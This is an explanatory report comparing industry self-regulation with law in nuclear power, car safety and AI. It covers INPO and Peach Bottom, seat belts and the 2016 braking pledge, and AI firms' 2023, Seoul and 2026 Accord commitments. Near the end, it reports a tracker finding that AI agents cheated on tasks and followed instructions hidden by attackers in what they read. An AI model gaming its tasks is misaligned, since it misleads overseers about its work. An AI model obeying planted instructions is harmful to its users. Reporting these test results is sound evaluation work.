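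The NRC also began with criticism, complaining in June 1986 of sloppy work and complacency. In November its chairman met the chief executive privately. Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to join the operators' shifts and make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

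Witnesses told the company's own investigators that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. They also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

King and Lenox write that INPO twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, however, the shutdown order followed the engineers' reports. Pate did not ask the company to show his criticisms to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the insurer until January 1988, nine months after the order. The insurer had been entitled to INPO's reports since 1984, so its access had not been enough to change the company either.

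Even the shutdown took time to have an effect. In September 1987 executives told the NRC that the problems lay mainly with the plant, not the head office. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and said the plant would not restart soon. The same month INPO again gave the plant its lowest rating. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

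By the end of January 1988, the reactors were still idle and Philadelphia Electric had accepted full responsibility. It had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear division, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, and was looking for another to lead the division.

INPO identified weak management as the cause more than two years before the shutdown. That counts in favour of its inspections, although its evaluators did not discover the sleeping. But INPO had no way to make the company respond. The company did not respond to the NRC's private warnings either, until the NRC shut the plant down. However, Peach Bottom is well known because peer pressure failed there. If another utility corrected its faults after a private letter from Pate, few people outside the industry would have heard about it.

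### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews and judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. He described safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. Camacho notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because severe accidents are so rare. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC commissioner as saying in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If the risk had stayed at that level, there would still have been a 25% chance of getting through the next forty years without one, so the record since then is encouraging but could be due to luck.

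Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure because they happen often enough. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work reduced these shutdowns and increased time at full output. But every utility joined INPO, so any such estimate has to assume what plants would have done without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead, where members and non-members operated side by side.

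The NRC might be the reason plants became safer, but POGO argues in its report that the agency repeatedly gave way to the industry in the 1980s and 1990s. If POGO is right, INPO or the utilities' own interests probably did more than the NRC to improve safety. However, POGO was campaigning for stricter regulation, and the NRC was strong enough to keep Peach Bottom closed.

Profit is another explanation. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry* describes an analysis by the power company Entergy that found plants with fewer NRC violations in 1997–99 ran closer to full capacity and cost less to operate. Safety may have made these plants more profitable, but good managers could also have both reduced violations and improved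 performance.

Changes of ownership provide a better test of whether profit makes plants safer. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these plants with changes at plants that were not sold. She found that safety improved and output rose after the sales. She explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

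In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such research. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. This gives the market account only modest support, though neither study suggests that competition made reactors more dangerous. All of these plants were still regulated by the NRC and belonged to INPO, so the sales do not show how competing owners would behave without either.

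### Why INPO did better

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample | Every American utility with a nuclear plant |
| Effect of one firm's accident on the others | Harms the industry's reputation | Can stop new plants and close existing ones |
| Who checked | The company itself | Visiting INPO teams |
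| Response to a persistent offender | Offers of help; expulsion in theory | Poor ratings, warnings to the chief executive, and the NRC if these failed |

With fewer firms and regular visits, utilities could see who was careless. They also gained less than chemical companies from neglecting safety. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that government regulation limited competition between utilities, so a careful one did not risk losing customers to a careless rival. In the two-firm game, this is like reducing the 4 that an unsafe firm takes from a safe one.

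Nuclear operators were also more exposed to one another's accidents than chemical companies were. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors, and hopes for a nuclear revival in the United States faded. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but an accident at one did not usually shut down the others. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by improving public relations instead of reducing pollution. That is harder to do after a reactor melts down.

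Because the two industries differ in all of these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Peach Bottom suggests that having few firms, a shared fear of accidents and competent inspectors is not enough, since the nuclear industry had all three and the plant still did not improve. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a regulator that could step in when peer pressure failed. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. King's later summary of what makes such programmes work also includes impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

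### New reactor companies and AI consortia

INPO may now have a free-rider problem of its own. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. A second hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies, so some of the newcomers may still join.

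The NRC, which backs up the industry's self-policing, is also reducing its oversight. Industry leaders said in May 2026 that changes at the agency would cut its routine inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Nieh has justified fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. It may be, but that culture developed under a regulator that could close a plant, and companies that have never run a reactor have not yet acquired it.

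In the Oxford study *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) apply the history of nuclear power and aviation to AI. They argue that industry bodies were key to safety in both sectors and could be important in AI, because companies have expertise and resources that can help address new risks without excessive burdens. They draw eight lessons, four from each industry, and make seven recommendations, five for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators.

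Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and an accident at one could bring new restrictions on all of them. But they compete for customers much more directly than utilities did in the 1980s, so a developer has more to lose by taking precautions its rivals don't, and showing those rivals how its systems work is riskier.

### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* Federal law covered both industries before their self-regulation began, so the useful comparison is with the years before each programme. Members of the chemical association were already reducing emissions at about the same rate before 1990 as afterwards. For nuclear plants, Rees's interviews suggest that practices before 1979 were poor, but they are not a measured trend.

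2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* Responsible Care attracted many of the dirtier firms without making them cut pollution faster, though it seems to have prevented some accidents. INPO reached every utility and found the problems at one of the worst, but could not correct them.

3. *What did the law add?* A federal reporting law let outsiders see what chemical plants released, and clean-air rules required better equipment. How much of the fall in emissions came from each is unclear. In nuclear power, the NRC's order achieved at Peach Bottom what more than two years of private criticism had not. Its contribution elsewhere is harder to measure, because utilities may have listened to INPO partly to avoid such an order.

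4. *What other pressures were at work?* Public anger after Bhopal and Three Mile Island pushed both industries to act, and in both, more efficient operation often went with better safety. Nuclear insurers could also see which plants INPO rated badly. For chemical companies, the prospect of stricter regulation was a reason to adopt a code, but without outside checks they could hold it off by joining whether or not they followed the code.

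## Car safety: from optional seat belts to a pledge that was kept

Car buyers can choose a safer car if somebody sells one and they can recognise it, whereas people who live beside a chemical plant rarely have a say in how it runs. The market account should therefore fit cars better than most products. The American industry offers two good tests. Ford tried to sell safety in 1956, ten years before any federal safety law for cars, and in 2016 nearly every carmaker promised to fit automatic brakes that no law yet required.

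### Ford's 1956 safety package

By 1955 researchers at Cornell University had shown that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though most drivers believed it was safer. Ford used this research in its 1956 models, all of which had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass, and a steering wheel that gave way slowly when the driver hit it. Buyers could add seat belts and interior padding for $25, or the padding alone for $16. Ronan (1979) calculates in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, that making belts standard would have cost Ford more than $37 million, for a device that few drivers had learned to use.

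Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget for safety, then began dropping the theme in early 1956 as Chevrolet pulled ahead. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to a museum note on The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

The sales figures give that conclusion little support. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, even though it had barely restyled its car and was competing against a restyled Chevrolet. About 45% of Ford buyers ordered the padding and between 11% and 14% ordered belts, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Buckle makers had mainly served the aircraft industry and were supplying about 50 a month. Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day, so its dealers ran short.

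Still, at least six in seven buyers went without belts, even though Ford was supplying them at cost. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay after Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, but only by assuming that every car on the road would have had belts immediately and that everyone would have worn them.

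General Motors, which sold half the country's cars, opposed the campaign. Ralph Nader later wrote that its executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off driving. If he was right, the industry had a voluntary norm against competing on safety. A committee of the carmakers' association, led by GM's safety engineer, wrote a report saying that belts were not essential to safe driving. The association shelved the report because Ford and Chrysler would not accept it, but also helped to block a national standard for belts. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in 1956, two thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac sold as options. Buyers willing to pay for safety could not tell a good belt from a bad one, which is the problem of hidden risk that Shavell describes.

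### Nader, the Senate and the 1966 Act

American carmakers made front lap belts standard around 1964, after several states had passed laws requiring them. A year later, Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers knew how to make crashes survivable but spent their money on styling instead. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings. Senator Robert Kennedy got GM's executives to admit that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit. Then reporters learned that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised to the subcommittee on television.

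Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer almost without opposition. It required the government to set minimum standards for every new car and manufacturers to notify owners of defects. The first standards, which covered seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns, applied to cars built from January 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the Act.

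According to NHTSA, there were 7.24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1950, 5.06 in 1960, 5.50 in 1966 and 3.35 in 1980. The rate fell by about 3.5% a year in the 1950s, rose in the early 1960s, and fell by about 3.5% a year again after the Act. If the decline of the 1950s would have resumed anyway, the Act added almost nothing. If the average pace from 1950 to 1966 (1.7% a year) is the better guide, the 1980 rate would have been about 4.3, and the actual rate was 22% lower. Safer cars don't account for all of that gap, because Congress also imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974.

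The official estimate of lives saved is much larger. Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, which NHTSA published in 2015, put the total at 613,501 between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them due to seat belts. Kahane estimated how many more people would have died in the same crashes if their cars had lacked the equipment. This is a good way to measure what belts and airbags do in a crash, but it does not isolate the effect of the law, because it counts equipment that carmakers fitted before they had to. Belts also did little good when people didn't wear them, and only about one driver in seven wore one in 1984, when New York became the first state to pass a law requiring adults to buckle up.

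### Do protected drivers take more risks?

Kahane's method also assumes that safety equipment doesn't change how people drive. The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In his account, drivers weigh the time saved by going faster against the chance of getting hurt. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who may then drive a little faster and put pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, at greater risk.

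To test this, Peltzman estimated how the death rate varied between 1947 and 1965 with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He used the result to predict what the rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without regulation. The actual rate was no lower. Fewer people died inside cars than predicted, but more pedestrians did, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

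NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for people in the front seat of a car by 45%. Belted drivers would need to have over 80% more crashes of the kind that kill to offset that benefit completely. But few people wore belts in 1972, so the new equipment was protecting drivers less than this, and a smaller change in behaviour would have been enough to cancel its effect.

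Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected in 1977 that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and trucks, which the car standards did not cover. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers did offset part of the benefit, but that regulation still saved many lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) had better evidence because states began requiring seat belt use at different times. They found that belts reduced deaths by less than NHTSA claimed, but they found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others. Peltzman was probably right that engineers overestimated the benefit, but wrong that it disappeared.

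### Crash tests that buyers could read

In the late 1970s NHTSA began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, which it later turned into star ratings. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, added a harder test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. No law requires a good rating, but buyers could now compare cars as easily on safety as on price, and within about a decade most new models did well. IIHS reports that drivers of cars rated "good" in this test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Careful people may be more likely to buy well-rated cars, though that could hardly explain so large a difference.

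Published safety scores can change car designs quickly, but carmakers improved what the tests measured, so somebody has to keep revising the tests. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test that strikes only the front corner on the driver's side, and just three of the first 11 luxury cars earned one of the top two grades. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but when IIHS later tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did as well. IIHS therefore began to rate that side too.

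### The braking pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In September 2015 ten carmakers with 57% of American sales committed to making it standard, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the market had committed. NHTSA and IIHS brokered the deal. Under the terms in IIHS (2016), each company would fit automatic braking and a collision warning to virtually all its light vehicles, which in practice meant 95%, by the production year starting in September 2022. Larger pickups and vans had three more years.

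Every company had to report its figures annually until it reached the target, and NHTSA and IIHS published them. The table shows the percentage of light vehicles with conforming brakes at eight of the 20 companies. The figures come from NHTSA's first report and two later IIHS reports, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

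| Production year ending in August | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | over 95 | over 95 |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 55 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 69 | 48 | 71 | 96 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 5 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |

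In the December 2020 report, ten companies had already met the target and five were below half. All 20 had met it by December 2023. Jaguar Land Rover's zero for 2020 is a little misleading because the company fitted automatic brakes to all its 2021 models but had not reported that they met the pledged standard.

Every large carmaker signed the pledge, so there are no comparable non-signers, and automatic brakes were spreading anyway. The ten companies that finished three years early might have done so without it. The late finishers are better evidence that the pledge mattered. GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each had automatic brakes on 70% to 75% of their cars in 2022 and on at least 96% in the final year. Four companies that sell such different cars would be unlikely to finish together without a shared deadline.

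IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, a modest effect in a country with around two million rear-end crashes a year. New cars replace old ones slowly, and many new cars would have had automatic emergency braking without the pledge.

### Why the carmakers kept it

Unlike the Responsible Care codes, the braking pledge set a measurable target. Companies promised to put one piece of equipment on 95% of vehicles by a fixed date, so nobody could argue about whether a company had complied. Few of the promises that AI companies have made to governments are as easy to check. The carmakers certified their own systems, but IIHS already tested cars on a track, and the magazine Consumer Reports recorded which models had the brakes as standard. When Fiat Chrysler reached only 14%, a Consumer Reports executive named it in the official announcement and said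 it had to explain how it would catch up.

Keeping the promise was also cheap. NHTSA puts the cost of its much stricter 2024 rule at $354 million a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. That is less than $25 for each of some 15 million new vehicles. Unlike a firm in the two-firm game, a carmaker that left out automatic emergency braking would have gained very little. It might also have lost customers, because NHTSA had decided in November 2015 that its ratings would recommend cars with the feature, according to the agency's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)*.

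Insurers also had a direct interest in automatic braking. When one car runs into the back of another, the insurer of the car behind usually pays for the damage to both, so it bears a cost of harm to others that the carmaker does not. Early studies found that automatic braking cut injury claims by as much as 35%. Insurers paid for the track where IIHS tested the brakes, and the IIHS chairman, who also headed an insurance company, said wider use would help more insurers decide whether to offer discounts.

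Finally, NHTSA could write a rule if the pledge failed, and it told the carmakers in 2016 that it would continue its regulatory work while it tracked their progress. Congress made the threat more definite in 2021 by ordering NHTSA to set a standard. In models of pre-emptive self-regulation, firms act under such a threat, but it is unclear from the record how much the threat mattered here compared with low cost and good ratings.

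### What the pledge left out

Some consumer groups had wanted a law from the start. In January 2016 the Center for Auto Safety, Consumer Watchdog and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency to make automatic braking compulsory. NHTSA refused a year later, partly because of the pledge. Consumers Union (2017) supported the pledge but called for faster progress and more advanced systems, and its policy director wanted every car to detect pedestrians and brake at highway speeds.

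In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that covers both. The table compares the rule, as summarized in National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, with the pledge.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph |
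| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 lb |
| Original deadline | Production year starting September 2022 | September 2029 |

A car could meet the pledge by slowing from 25 to 15 miles per hour before hitting the car in front. Stopping from 62 miles per hour requires the brakes to absorb almost ten times as much energy. The percentage target also let companies leave automatic brakes off some vehicles. In 2023, more than 95% of GM's vehicles had them, even counting its heavier trucks, of which only 6% did.

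Many companies went beyond the pledge, and by 2023 most new cars could usually detect pedestrians. But David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in Carrier Management (2024) that these systems did not work well in the dark, which is why IIHS had asked for a rule. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, which is more injuries than IIHS expected the pledge to prevent in total.

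The pledge produced results while the rule was still years away. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that it could not realistically require the brakes before 2025, and its record makes that estimate believable. According to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, by 2022 the agency had issued six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered from it between 2012 and 2015, all six of them late. A rule as undemanding as the pledge might have come sooner than the one NHTSA finally wrote, but nobody can say by how much.

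The industry has fought the rule, even though it kept the pledge. Its main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024, got only minor changes, and sued in January 2025. The group says that no available technology can practically meet the requirements and that cars built to them would brake unpredictably. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. That September, NHTSA also agreed to the industry's request to delay its new ratings for pedestrian braking by a year, as Shepardson reported in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

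On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency still has to take public comments and adopt the change, so the 2029 deadline remains in force for now, although the headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final. NHTSA says the technology has progressed more slowly than it expected, and that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking.

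Both can be right about the facts, because the brakes in those cars may satisfy the pledge but not the rule. The carmakers' conduct fits the economics of the pledge well, since they agreed to a standard that good systems could already meet in 2016 and resisted one that would force them to develop better systems by a set date.

### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* Deaths per mile fell through the 1950s but were rising again in the five years before the 1966 Act. Automatic brakes spread to nearly all new cars before any federal rule on them took effect.

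2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* Ford's campaign pushed GM into offering belts, but as an option that few people bought and that failed an independent test. The braking pledge did reach the slowest companies, though not all of their heavier trucks.

3. *What did the law add?* The 1966 Act put basic equipment in every new car, whether or not the buyer asked for it. By 1980 the death rate was somewhere between no lower and about a fifth lower than earlier trends would predict. The 2024 rule has yet to bind anyone, so its benefits are still estimates.

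4. *What other pressures were at work?* Nader's book and GM's detectives made car safety a national issue. Crash ratings then let buyers reward safer designs, and insurers paid for many of the tests. State laws on wearing belts mattered as much as federal laws on fitting them.

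## What AI companies promised governments, and what they did

The carmakers' braking pledge named one device, one percentage and one date. AI companies have made much broader promises to governments, from testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon to doing research on bias, and have rarely said how much they would do or by when. There are three main sets: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

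| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 15 companies in 2023 and Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main promise | Test new models, protect them from theft and report on them | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and keep severe risks below set limits | Four layers of controls and audits |
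| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's own board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None stated |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document's eight commitments vary greatly in strength. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of their safety tests, but they would only "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and each other. An outsider can check whether a company has published a report, but would struggle to prove that it had failed to work toward sharing information.

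The promises were also narrower than they appear in the list. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a new model as powerful as GPT-4 untested without breaking its promise. The September group signed a version that covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applied to developers some way behind the leaders.

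The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same subjects. President Trump later revoked the executive order that followed, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

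| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
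| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%. (The study prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50%, so the table uses that figure.)

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the study suggests that the promises already fitted the early signatories' business better. Inflection complicates this explanation, because it signed in July 2023 but scored no better than the weakest of the September group. The other six early signatories were the only ones that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside it. Some members earned a point for sharing information about risks because they belonged to the forum, but that was one indicator in 30, worth only about three percentage points.

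The promises were probably easiest to keep for companies that were already building the most capable models and publishing research on their safety. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so nobody can say how much the pledge changed what any company did.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The study also gives 22.9% in one place, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.)

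A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The researchers gave credit only for published evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of what they did. Some also develop few models, so they have little to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without revealing much about their defences.

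The scoring was generous in other places. The pledge to protect children did not say what that required, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta received the point because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

MIT Technology Review had put questions directly to the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. According to the study's summary, their answers showed progress on safety testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report faults. The companies' own accounts therefore showed some of the same weaknesses that the published evidence did.

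### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul signatories included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework, a policy under which dangerous capabilities in its models trigger safeguards or a halt, before the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

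This is the most demanding requirement in the three pledges. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It can withhold commercially sensitive details if it thinks the harm from publishing them would outweigh the public benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks.

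Some companies already had a framework when they signed, as the UK government acknowledged at the time. The rest had until 10 February 2025. Nine days later, the watchdog group The Midas Project reported that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the stronger frameworks had vague thresholds.

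An undated list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also shows six of the original 16 companies without a framework for severe risks. If these six are the companies that received an F, the other ten had published something by the deadline, but four of those documents were incomplete. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 of the 20 eventual signatories as having published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Nvidia had brought the total to 12 by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

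The eight companies without a framework were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight included all three Chinese signatories. Some of the eight may not build frontier models, the only kind the commitments cover, but all had promised a framework. In June 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none.

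The deadline probably had some effect, since fewer companies would have published around the agreed date if they had been moving at their own pace. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks and reports that more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025. But the pledge put no pressure on companies that missed the deadline, and of those METR listed as not having published a framework, only Nvidia had done so by the end of the year.

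### Independent ratings in 2026

The most detailed recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. The index covers much more than the pledges, but one of its six categories is safety frameworks. The table also shows which companies signed at Seoul.

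| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not rated | F | F |

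Four companies' grades fell in seven months and only Meta's rose. Signing the Seoul pledge did not reliably predict a company's grade. Mistral signed and ranked last, behind Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not signed. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations, so legal requirements may have raised their grades somewhat, which the pledge failed to do for Mistral.

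The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But they said the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release. No company got more than a D+ in the category for catastrophic risks from future systems.

These judgements come from a small panel with strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for tougher action on AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add the safeguards they need. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and received the lowest grades apart from Z.ai's. They may have lost points for not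 answering, as companies did in the study of the 2023 pledge, or they may have had little to report.

Companies are also disclosing less about their models. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition added questions and companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the true decline is probably smaller. IBM came first with 95 points, but it never published the framework it had promised at Seoul.

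Ratings of policies and disclosure do not measure how the models behave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of AI agents, summarised in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they read, while an Nvidia model followed such instructions 94.3% of the time. All five companies had signed the Accord two months earlier. That was too soon for the Accord to have changed these models, but the results show how widely the signatories' models differed when it began.

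### The Accord's four layers

Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier pledges but not the Accord, and no company from outside the United States signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's text, which describes four layers that each company will put in place.

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
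2. *An internal team.* Staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor.* An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. *A board committee.* An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

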